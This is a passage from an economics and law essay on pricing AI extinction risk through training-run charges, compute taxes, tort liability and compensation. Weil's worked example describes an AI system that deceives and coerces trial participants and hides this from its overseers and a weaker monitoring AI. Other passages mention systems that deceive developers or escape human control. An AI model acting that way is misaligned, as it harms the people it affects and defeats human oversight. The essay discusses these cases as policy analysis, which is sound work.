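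Bressler and Heal also recommend reporting the number of deaths per unit of emissions before converting it into money, so that readers can separate the count from the ethical choice of how to value the deaths. This is easy to do for AI, since an added extinction risk of one in a million is 8,200 expected deaths worldwide.

### The price of a training run

The AI counterpart replaces the long chain from emissions to deaths with a single probability:

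social cost per unit = added extinction risk per unit × sum of everyone's VSL.

The unit could be a training run, the release of a model or an hour of computing. For one training run that adds a one-time extinction risk of one in a million, the summed VSLs from the earlier tables give these charges. The last column spreads each charge over the 240 million chip-hours of a run that uses 100,000 chips for 100 days.

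| Whose deaths count, and at what VSL | Charge for the run | Charge per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only, $10 million each | $3.4 billion | $14 |
| Everyone, scaled to income (elasticity 1) | $13 billion | $54 |
| Everyone, OECD world average | $22 billion | $92 |
| Everyone, $10 million each | $82 billion | $342 |

If such a chip rents for about $3 an hour, the run's computing costs around $720 million. The income-scaled charge is 18 times that, so it would make up most of the developer's budget even at a risk this small.

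A developer facing the $13 billion charge would go ahead only if it expected the run to earn more than $13 billion above its other costs. It could also reduce the charge by $1.3 billion by cutting the added risk by a tenth, if the regulator could verify the cut and adjusted the charge to match. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in deploying a system should wait six months for better tools to inspect the model, and be as careful as if it owned the world. Under this charge, waiting would be profitable if the tools halved the risk and the delay cost the company less than $6.5 billion.

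Discounting matters less here than it does for carbon. If the danger arises ten years after the run, a 2% rate lowers the $13 billion only to about $10.7 billion. The choice of unit matters more than the discount rate. A charge on release doesn't cover models that escape or are stolen before release, while a charge on training doesn't depend on how carefully the company deploys the model. A regulator could split the charge between the two stages, but charging the full amount at both would count the same risk twice.

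### Proposals to tax AI

Jones ends his paper on safety spending by pointing to the "huge externalities" of AI labs' work, meaning the costs it imposes on others. He asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research, but he doesn't propose a rate.

The method above can be used to set a tax per chip. Suppose that developers and their customers buy 10 million AI chips a year, and that their use adds an extinction risk of one in a million. The $13 billion of expected harm then comes to $1,300 a chip, a modest addition to a price in the tens of thousands of dollars. But if AI adds a risk of 0.1% a year, as Ord's estimate implies when spread evenly over a century, the tax is $1.3 million a chip, which would end sales. The tax on a chip would also be the same whether a hospital used it to read medical images or a developer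 used it to try to build superintelligence.

Jones's question combines two separate decisions. The right tax depends on how much harm a chip does, while the right safety budget depends on how much risk another dollar of research removes, so the tax revenue could match the budget only by coincidence. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* also points out that a tax that sharply cuts the use of AI raises little money. Low revenue would be a sign of success for a purely corrective tax, but a problem for a safety program that depended on the money.

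An older proposal, from the Effective Altruism Forum post *Data Taxation*, is to tax training data to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence. The revenue could fund safety research, among other uses. The post acknowledges that it is difficult to discourage models that could lead to artificial general intelligence without also holding back useful narrow models.

The most thorough recent treatment is *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, alongside higher electricity bills and lost jobs. They say that a corrective tax rate should be close to the harm from one more unit of activity. But they call the probability and the expected harm of a catastrophe "inherently speculative", and for the dangers of large models they suggest taxing unusually high profits instead. Such a tax is easier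 to collect, but it doesn't reward safety, because a company that earned the same profit from a safer model would pay the same tax.

Most of the current political interest in AI taxes comes from concerns other than extinction. The Cato Institute (2026) lists Andrew Yang, Bill Gates and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson among those who favor taxing computing power or robots, mainly out of concern for jobs. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying that a compute tax "has become much more mainstream in the last three months". *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each use of a model to protect government revenue and living standards. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of calculations each company performs, to reward efficiency.

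The case against these taxes is also mostly about jobs. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that mass unemployment is very unlikely and that labor's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Even if that is right, it does not affect the case for charging for extinction risk. But a tax designed to replace lost payroll taxes would match the harm from extinction risk only by coincidence.

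### Measuring the dose

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, and utilities and oil companies already measure how much fuel they sell. Researchers have also measured how death rates change with temperature. But nobody knows how much risk a given amount of AI computing adds. Of two training runs of the same size, one could produce a weather model and the other a system that deceives its developers, and better algorithms let each new run produce a more capable model with the same chips.

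The usual reply is that carbon figures are also rough, and that charging nothing is itself a guess that the harm is zero. Standard tax theory shows when this reply holds. Let h be the true harm per unit and t the tax. If developers gain steadily less from each further unit of computing, the loss to society from a wrong tax is proportional to (h − t)², and the loss from no tax is proportional to h². A wrong tax is therefore better than none if it is less than twice the true harm.

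A regulator who is unsure of the harm h does best on average by charging its mean. Suppose a run adds either one in a million or one in 100 million to the probability of catastrophe, with equal chance. The harm is then $13 billion or $130 million, and the mean is about $6.6 billion. If the higher figure is right, charging the mean achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain. If the lower figure is right, the charge is 50 times too high, and society loses about a third as much as it would have gained in the first case. Charging the mean therefore works on average, but a developer who believes the lower figure has good reason to object.

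A charge would work better if it were based on each system's safety test results instead of the amount of computing. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without making their models safer.

### Thresholds

Extinction risk may not grow smoothly with the amount of computing used. Suppose 999 training runs are harmless and the thousandth produces a system that can escape human control, which adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. The average risk is one in a million per run, which is priced at $13 billion. Charging that amount for every run would stop many harmless ones, and the developer of the dangerous run would pay only a thousandth of the $13 trillion cost of its risk.

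However, if nobody can tell in advance which run will be dangerous, each should be charged the average, because each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the dangerous one. The charge should rise only for runs that someone has reason to suspect, such as those much larger than any before. Carbon emissions can also cross thresholds. Rennert and colleagues include a rough allowance for the sudden collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet, and they expect that adding other tipping points would raise their estimate.

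If regulators know roughly where the danger starts, a limit is better than a tax. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits on quantity tend to work better than prices when harm rises steeply and the cost of compliance is uncertain. A tax that is slightly too low would let companies pass the point where the danger starts, and regulators could not correct the rate after an extinction. But a limit must be based on something measurable. Faivre and Cen call cutoffs based on computing or model size brittle, because companies can restructure their work to stay just below them.

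### Rivals who would build it anyway

A comment on *Data Taxation* raises another difference between AI training and carbon emissions. A thousand motorists do a thousand times as much harm as one, so each should pay the same. But the first company to train a more powerful kind of model adds a lot of risk, and a company that later trains a similar one adds less.

Suppose two companies are each about to build the same dangerous system, and the extinction risk is one in a million whether one or both of them build it. Each can truthfully say that its decision makes no difference, since the other will go ahead. If the regulator accepts this argument from both, neither pays for the $13 billion of harm they impose together. Charging each the full amount would collect $26 billion for the same harm. Charging only the first to finish would collect the right amount and give each company a reason to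 let the other go first, which would slow a race.

The excuse is therefore weak when one regulator can charge every rival, because the charge changes what all of them do, but it is stronger when the rival is abroad. If a US tax moved a training run to a country with weaker safety rules, the risk would rise. Faivre and Cen note that coordination between countries would reduce this problem, and that a tax on the use of AI is harder to escape than a tax on data centers, since customers don't move as easily as computing does. A country could then tax foreign models sold to its residents the same as domestic ones. This wouldn't work for a model that a foreign government builds for its own use.

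### Benefits that go to others

AI also brings benefits that its developers are not paid for, such as medical discoveries that any hospital can use. A corrective tax should allow for those, and with the same VSL they can be large. About 60 million people die each year, so 8,200 deaths are about 1 in 7,300 of the yearly total. If a training run led to medical advances that prevented that many deaths, the benefit would cancel the whole cost of a one-in-a-million extinction risk. (Most of those saved would be old, so the comparison is less favorable in years of life.)

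Governments can address this by paying for the benefits separately, through research grants or prizes for new drugs. Separate payments are better than a lower risk charge on all AI because a company that builds a safe medical model would receive the payment and owe little of the charge. Only benefits that require the dangerous system should reduce its charge, though they could reduce it to zero or turn it into a subsidy.

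### When the expected loss has no limit

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, Weitzman argued that a few very bad possibilities could dominate a calculation like the social cost of carbon. This result, known as the dismal theorem, depends on a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Weitzman thought uncertainty about the climate has a fat tail because there are too few observations of extreme warming to rule out the worst cases.

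The utility function from earlier, with γ = 2 and ū = 7, shows the problem. Today's consumption is 1 and gives a utility of 6. A person loses 9 units of utility if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, 99 if it falls to a hundredth, and 999 if it falls to a thousandth. In the table, each tenfold worse outcome is either 10 times less likely than the one before (the fatter tail) or 100 times less likely. The last column uses the fatter tail, with losses capped at 6, the loss from death.

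| Consumption falls to | Expected loss, 10 times less likely each step | Expected loss, 100 times less likely each step | Fatter tail, loss capped at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (probability 1%) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 1/100 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All further steps | No limit | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Total | No limit | 0.101 | 0.067 |

With the fatter tail, every further step adds another 0.1, so the expected loss is infinite. In Weitzman's version, the amount people today would give up to guarantee one more unit of future consumption also has no limit. He made this amount finite by capping the loss, and the cap works like a VSL for civilization. But the amount then depends heavily on the cap and grows without limit as the cap rises.

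William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard climate-economy models, replied in a 2009 working paper that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail has to be fat enough for the utility function, as the middle column shows. The utility function also has to treat consumption near zero as an unlimited loss, which implies that society should give up nearly everything to remove even the tiniest chance of it. People plainly don't behave that way. Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that if an extra dollar can be worth only so much to someone who has almost nothing, the infinity disappears, and a fat tail can even justify spending less than a thin one.

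John Horowitz and Andreas Lange later argued that the theorem doesn't imply that society should spend everything it has on prevention. Even if the first guaranteed dollar of future consumption had infinite value, that dollar would ensure that nobody's consumption fell to zero, so the next dollar would have only a finite value.

A charge based on the VSL already has a cap. In these models extinction reduces utility to zero but no lower, and its probability can't exceed one, so uncertainty about the probability can't make the expected harm infinite. With income-scaled VSLs, the loss of everyone alive is valued at $13 quadrillion, and a regulator multiplies that by the average of the probabilities it considers plausible. The cap would fail only if AI could cause outcomes that people consider worse than death, and the VSL doesn't measure how bad those outcomes would be.

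But Weitzman's warning about the size of the cap still applies. People now alive have roughly 330 billion years of life left between them. Matheny estimated that humanity's future would contain 16 quadrillion years of life, almost 50,000 times as many. Valuing each of those years the same as a year of a living person's life would raise the charge for the one-in-a-million training run from $13 billion to more than $600 trillion, or over five years of world output. No company could pay that, so the charge would amount to a ban. A regulator who wanted to give future people some weight, but less than that, would have to choose a charge between those two amounts, and couldn't derive it from wage studies or surveys about living people's own risks.

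## Whether these figures could set compensation

A corrective tax goes to the government, so the people who bear the risk may get nothing. The same figures could instead set a payment to them. At a VSL of $10 million, a developer whose system adds a one-time extinction risk of one in a million would pay each American $10, or $3.4 billion in total. The argument that the developer then owes them nothing more has five premises:

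1. The VSL shows what people would accept for bearing the risk.
2. The people exposed resemble the people whose choices economists have measured.
3. The parties, or a court, can agree on the probability.
4. The developer can pay.
5. Payment settles the claim.

### Would $10 be enough?

A bystander who has agreed to nothing could reasonably demand more than workers do, or refuse. For small risks, the amount people would demand to accept a risk is close to the amount they would pay to avoid it, but at a risk of 1 in 20 the two differ widely. Eric Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, think that when the two differ, the amount people would demand is the right measure, even if nobody could pay it. (Eric Posner is the son of the judge who priced the particle accelerator.) The first premise is therefore reasonable for a one-in-a-million risk but fails for risks near the ceiling above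 which no payment compensates.

Paying everyone an average price also undercompensates anyone who values safety more than average. If one person has a VSL of $5 million and another has one of $15 million, a $10 payment is $5 more than the first person needs and $5 less than the second needs. For a risk this small, the problem is easy to fix, since paying every American $30 would satisfy people with VSLs of up to $30 million and cost about $10 billion.

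The assumption that bystanders resemble workers is harder to defend. Critics of the wage studies say that many workers take dangerous jobs because they have few other options. Posner and Sunstein accept that such choices may not be fully voluntary, but reply that a government does not help workers by making them buy more safety than they want. This reply works when workers pay for their own safety through lower wages. Posner and Sunstein note that the analysis changes when someone else pays. Bystanders are in that situation, since a low VSL saves them no money if the developer pays.

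Children are even less like the workers in the studies. Posner and Sunstein cite a study of bicycle helmets in which parents' purchases implied a VSL of $2.7 million for a child aged five to nine, compared with $4.0 million for adults who bought helmets for themselves. They reject the lower figure as a measure of the child's loss because it measures only what parents will spend. They prefer to value the years of life a child stands to lose. On that basis, if a 40-year-old with 40 years left got $10 for the one-in-a-million risk, a five-year-old with 75 years left would get about $19.

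### What courts award for a death

Courts already set compensation for deaths, and they mostly don't use the VSL. In most US states, a family that sues over a wrongful death can recover the income or support it has lost, and often something for grief. It can also recover for the victim's medical bills and suffering before death. But the award leaves out the value of life to the person who died, which lawyers call hedonic loss. When Posner and Sunstein wrote, only Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico allowed damages for it. Elsewhere, if a retired person who lived on savings and had no dependents died instantly, a court could award little more than the cost of the funeral.

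Posner and Sunstein compared court awards with agencies' VSLs and with payments from the fund that Congress set up for victims of the September 11 attacks. The fund largely followed tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. It paid for lost earnings and added $250,000 for each victim and $100,000 for each surviving spouse and child.

| Value placed on a death | Median | Mean |
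|---|---|---|
| Court awards, 2001 | $961,000 | $3.8 million |
| September 11 fund | $1.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Federal agencies, after 2000 | $5.9 million | $5.4 million |

Leaving out hedonic loss greatly lowers damages for the deaths of older people. In a 1995 Mississippi case, a jury awarded $300,000 for the death of a 75-year-old man whose lost income came to $66,311. The defendant asked the court to reduce the award to that amount plus a few thousand dollars in expenses. The court refused because Mississippi then allowed damages for hedonic loss.

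Under the usual court measure, damages for extinction would be almost nothing, because courts count mainly the losses of survivors and there would be no survivors. Pressman, writing in the Hastings Law Journal, says that leaving out the dead person's own loss may not be a mistake if the law is meant to repair past harm, since nobody can compensate the dead. But leaving it out makes deadly activities too cheap, so it is a mistake if the law is also meant to prevent deaths. Posner and Sunstein want courts to start from the agencies' VSL, about $6 million at the time, and add the losses of survivors. They expected this to at least double the average award.

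They also explain how paying for a risk relates to paying for a death. Suppose 10,000 people would each want $600 to face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. A company could pay each of them $600 in advance, or pay $6 million to the estate of the one person who, on average, dies. It expects to pay $6 million either way, so it has the same reason to be careful. Courts normally make companies pay afterwards, because it is hard to know in advance who is exposed and by how much. But Posner and Sunstein note that some courts have ordered payment for a risk alone when the harm would come only in the distant future.

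Compensation for an extinction would have to be paid in advance, because nobody could pay it afterwards. Paying in advance is easier in one way than for most hazards, because everyone alive is exposed. A court would not have to identify who is at risk, though it would still have to estimate how large the risk is.

### Charging for the near miss

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) has the most developed proposal for making developers pay for catastrophes that no court could compensate afterwards. In tort cases, courts ordinarily award compensatory damages, which make up for the harm a victim has suffered, and can sometimes add punitive damages. Weil would use punitive damages to charge a developer whose system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

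In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. Each of 100 participants suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is

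0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Divided among the 100 plaintiffs, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The jury uses the VSL to value the catastrophe. A trillion dollars is the value of 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. If the 0.2% were instead a chance of extinction, valued at $13 quadrillion with income-scaled VSLs, punitive damages would be $26 trillion, or $260 billion for each plaintiff.

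Weil prefers lawsuits to a tax on AI because it is hard to measure how much risk a developer's actions add, while a court can often trace a harm to a particular system. Lawsuits also don't require the government to know how to make AI safe. A regulator can require established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable. A company that expects to pay for the risk it creates has a reason to look for new precautions. For the same reason, Weil favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care.

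The $2 billion is the right amount only if the system was certain to fail in a way that brought the developer to court. Suppose there was just a one-in-ten chance of that. The developer would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Weil has a general formula, which he mentions in the interview with AXRP, that corrects for this. A plaintiff's punitive award is

N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ).

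N is the expected harm from catastrophes that courts could not compensate, Cₚ is the plaintiff's own harm, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. Eₚ is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when precautions cut harm like the plaintiff's by 1%, and Eₐ is the average of that figure across all compensable harms. In the clinical trial example, if Eₚ equals Eₐ and the failure was certain, Cₜ is $10 million and each plaintiff gets $20 million, a hundredth of $2 billion. If the failure instead had a one-in-ten chance of happening, Cₜ is $1 million, each plaintiff gets $200 million, and the total is $20 billion.

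The rarer such near misses are, the larger each award has to be, and eventually no company can pay it. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of being sued, its expected payment for the risk is at most $1 billion, which is the income-scaled price of an extinction risk of 1 in 13 million. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

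Developers could also make near misses rarer without making catastrophes less likely. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this danger. He would counter it by giving heavy weight to the last ratio in the formula, so that the largest awards go to people whose injuries could have been prevented only by measures that also reduce the catastrophic risk. A jury would then have to estimate that ratio too.

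### The legal limits

Current law would probably block the award in Weil's example. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which he thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in cases of harm from AI. Because the Constitution guarantees due process, courts are also reluctant to allow punitive damages many times larger than compensatory damages, and those in the clinical trial are 200 times as large.

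Weil argues that state courts have the power to drop the recklessness requirement, and that a state legislature or Congress could do so too. He prefers legislation because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay, and a rule that courts develop only after an accident comes too late to affect the decisions that led to it.

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic about existing law. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it could not reduce the risk, since such damages are available for conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. Punitive damages help with recklessness, but they don't remove the limit on the size of the award.

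Even if courts allowed the full award, the 100 plaintiffs would receive $2 billion, and the many other people the catastrophe could have killed would get nothing. Dividing the money equally among everyone alive would give each person about 24 cents. The award can still deter, because a developer's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on who receives the money. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that legislation could direct part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. That could benefit everyone by lowering future risks, but it wouldn't compensate them for the risk they have already run.

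### Asking a jury for the probability

If experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 1,000, a jury will hear one expert for each side and have little basis for choosing between them. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. The jury also needs to decide only how much risk the developer should have seen in one system at its release, not how likely AI in general is to cause extinction.

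In the AXRP interview, he adds that juries don't have to be accurate in each case, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. A developer that expects the right award on average has the right incentive. This defense works for deterrence but not for compensation, since overpaying one plaintiff doesn't help another who gets a tenth of the proper amount.

It also assumes that developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award $100 million or $100 billion. The average award is about $50 billion, but a developer with $10 billion would pay only about $5 billion on average. Random errors in awards would then make developers pay too little for the risk, even if juries are right on average.

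Developers have some of the best evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, and making them pay for the risk can discourage them from gathering more. A company can use its tests for dangerous behavior to show that it was careful, but Ramakrishnan points out that the same records help plaintiffs prove that it knew of the danger. He concludes that lawsuits alone can make matters worse, and that the government or neutral experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating the risks properly. An advance payment would have the same problem if a developer could lower it by not looking for risks.

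People would still disagree about the risk after a court had settled on a number. If the court decides that the risk is 1 in a million, a person who believes it is 1 in 1,000 will want $10,000 and receive $10. It is sensible for a court to compensate people according to the facts it finds rather than what each of them fears, but the $10 leaves people as well off as before only if they accept the court's estimate.

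### What a developer can pay

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Even if the company could spend a full year of that revenue on compensation, the money would cover only very small risks.

| Who gets paid, and at what VSL | Largest one-time extinction risk that $70 billion covers |
|---|---|
| Americans only, $10 million each | 1 in 49,000 |
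| Everyone, scaled to income (elasticity 1) | 1 in 190,000 |
| Everyone, OECD world average | 1 in 320,000 |
| Everyone, $10 million each | 1 in 1.2 million |

Compensating Americans alone for a 1% risk would take almost 500 years of that revenue at the straight-line price. Paying in shares would help somewhat, since a company worth $1 trillion could compensate Americans for a risk of about 1 in 3,400 by giving all of its stock to the public. If the US government paid the rest out of taxes, Americans would be funding their own compensation.

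Insurance can't fill the gap either. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies are for around $10 billion, which covers about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. His paper treats harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable, but he would start from a lower limit and raise it if a company showed it could buy more cover. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and cause damages beyond any plausible policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even larger.

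Ramakrishnan gives an example of how much this can weaken a developer's incentives. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets, its model could cause $200 billion in damage, and three safety programs are available.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

Moving from the basic program to the comprehensive one costs $190 million and lowers the expected damage by 0.9% of $200 billion, or $1.8 billion, so it is worthwhile for society. But under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. The comprehensive program lowers the developer's expected loss by only $45 million, and the advanced program, which costs $40 million more than the basic one, lowers it by $25 million, so the developer will choose the basic program.

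Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, under which a developer that took reasonable care doesn't have to pay. The comprehensive program could then save the developer its whole $5 billion if a catastrophe happened, which is a stronger reason to pay for it. Weil objects that negligence requires only well-established precautions, which may not be enough for the most dangerous systems. He would make developers buy insurance, and require more cover the more dangerous a model could be. A developer that couldn't find an insurer or enough capital of its own would not be allowed to deploy the model.

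Compulsory insurance would help with disasters that leave insurers in business. It would do very little by itself about extinction, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a risk if it will never have to pay the claim. Extinction risk would affect the premium only through the punitive damages the insurer might have to pay after a near miss.

However, a developer's inability to pay doesn't make the compensation too high, just as a builder who can't afford to compensate the neighbors for blasting isn't entitled to a discount. If the VSL and the probability are right but the fourth premise fails, that is a reason not to impose the risk.

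### The same sum for everyone?

A developer that compensated the whole world would have to decide whether to pay poor people less. The next table uses the four income groups from earlier and a one-time extinction risk of one in a million. The last column divides the cost of the income-scaled payments equally.

| Output per head | Number of people | Scaled to income (elasticity 1) | Equal, at a VSL of $10 million | Equal share of the scaled total |
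|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.4 billion | $5.81 | $10 | $1.55 |
| $11,000 | 2.8 billion | $1.28 | $10 | $1.55 |
| $2,500 | 3.3 billion | $0.29 | $10 | $1.55 |
| $800 | 700 million | $0.09 | $10 | $1.55 |
| Total cost | 8.2 billion | $13 billion | $82 billion | $13 billion |

If compensation means leaving people exactly as well off by their own preferences, the scaled payments are correct. Splitting the same total equally would give the poorest group about 17 times what they would accept, but the richest group only about a quarter of what they would accept.

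Posner and Sunstein defend lower values for people in poorer countries. In their clearest case, a US rule requires foreign factories to install a safety device. Each worker would pay at most $20 for the protection, but the device lowers their wages by $30. Valuing the workers' lives at the American rate would justify the rule even though it leaves them worse off. When Americans bear the cost and foreigners benefit, Posner and Sunstein call the extra value a transfer of wealth. Such a transfer may be desirable, but they think a government should make it openly, as part of its foreign policy.

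The factory case doesn't apply to payments from an AI developer, because the recipients bear none of the cost and a larger payment can only make them better off. The point about transfers does apply, but it assumes that the developer was entitled to impose the risk for 9 cents. If the release earns the developer $20 billion and the scaled payments cost $13 billion, the developer keeps the remaining $7 billion. If the people bearing the risk could refuse as a group, they would probably demand part of that gain, and the poorest would have no reason to settle for the smallest share.

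In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein (2023) lists arguments for a single VSL within the United States, including that it respects people's equality, gives the same weight to harm to poor people as to harm to rich people, avoids the insult of putting a lower price on some lives, and redistributes some wealth. These arguments seem stronger for a cash payment than for a safety rule, because recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most.

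Scaled payments for ordinary hazards put poor people in particular danger, because a company can save money by moving the hazard to a poor area. This objection doesn't apply to extinction risk, which falls on everyone wherever the computers are. The remaining practical problem is that sending 9 cents to each of 700 million people would probably cost more than the payments themselves. A developer could instead fund vaccines or clean water for these people, if the recipients would value them at least as much as the money.

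### Can the benefits of AI count as payment?

AI companies could argue that they already compensate people by providing useful systems. This applies the argument in Jones's models to individuals. If a person gets $50 of benefit from a system and would want $10 to accept its risk, they are better off with both the benefit and the risk than with neither.

Only the part of the benefit that people don't pay for can count as compensation. A subscriber who pays $20 for a service worth $25 to them gains $5, which covers only half of a $10 risk. As with a corrective tax, benefits count only if they require the risky system.

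The benefit also has to reach the person who bears the risk. If one American gains $50 from a release and another, who never uses AI, gains nothing, the release passes a benefit-cost test, but the second person still receives none of the $10. Health benefits reach people unevenly too. To offset an added one-in-a-million risk, an 80-year-old with a 5% yearly risk of death would need that risk to fall by only one part in 50,000, while a 20-year-old with a yearly risk of 0.1% would need a fall of one part in 1,000.

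Tort lawyers disagree about whether benefits to third parties should reduce what a developer pays. Ramakrishnan gives the example of releasing a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, which could help some attackers but help defenders more. He prefers negligence partly because it lets a court weigh such benefits, whereas strict liability would discourage releases that do more good than harm. Weil would keep the developer fully liable and reward the benefits separately, as a government could under a corrective tax.

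Weil's separation is better for setting compensation. Benefits to defenders may justify a release, but they don't compensate anyone who received no protection. A developer could count free medical advice or a lower risk of disease toward what it owes a particular person, if that person values the benefit enough, but it can't count benefits to other people.

### A price without consent

An advance payment should not cancel claims that courts can still handle. A worker who gets extra pay for danger may still receive benefits after an injury, and a person who accepts $10 for an extinction risk hasn't agreed to let a developer injure them in some other way. But if the developer paid in advance for every possible death and also paid the victims' families, it would pay for the same risk twice. It would make more sense to pay in advance only for disasters after which no courts would function or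 the developer couldn't pay, and to handle the rest through lawsuits.

A more basic objection is that nobody asked the people exposed whether they wanted to take the risk. A buyer can't take someone's house just by paying its market value, because the owner has a right to refuse. But a driver who accidentally dents a parked car owes the cost of the repair, whether or not the owner would have agreed to the damage. If a payment based on the VSL settles the whole claim, the law treats a risk of extinction like the accidental dent, even though the developer chose to impose the risk.

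Posner and Sunstein similarly apply the VSL to deaths from carelessness. They say it doesn't directly fit intentional killing, where a standard amount of about $6 million could serve only as a floor. An AI release falls somewhere between the two, because the developer doesn't want anyone to die but may know about the risk and go ahead anyway.

Requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, since one person among 8.2 billion could then block any release, and young children can't consent. Societies allow many risks without asking each person. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, but most people gain from traffic, and many impose the same danger on others by driving. By contrast, very few of the people exposed to AI risk run an AI company. A legislature could consent on behalf of its citizens, though the US Congress has no authority to accept a risk for people in India.

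Those who favor a price reply that refusing to set one doesn't make the risk go away. It lets developers add to the risk without paying for it, while the people exposed get neither a choice nor any money. Posner and Sunstein make the same point about courts, arguing that awarding nothing for a death is hardly less demeaning than putting a dollar value on a life, which many people find demeaning.

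This is a good reply to someone who opposes any price and proposes nothing else, but it doesn't answer someone who wants the government to forbid the risk, because a ban doesn't treat the risk as free. A government can also charge for a risk and keep the power to stop it. Drivers who carry liability insurance still need a license, and a developer that had paid every American $10 could still need permission to release its system.
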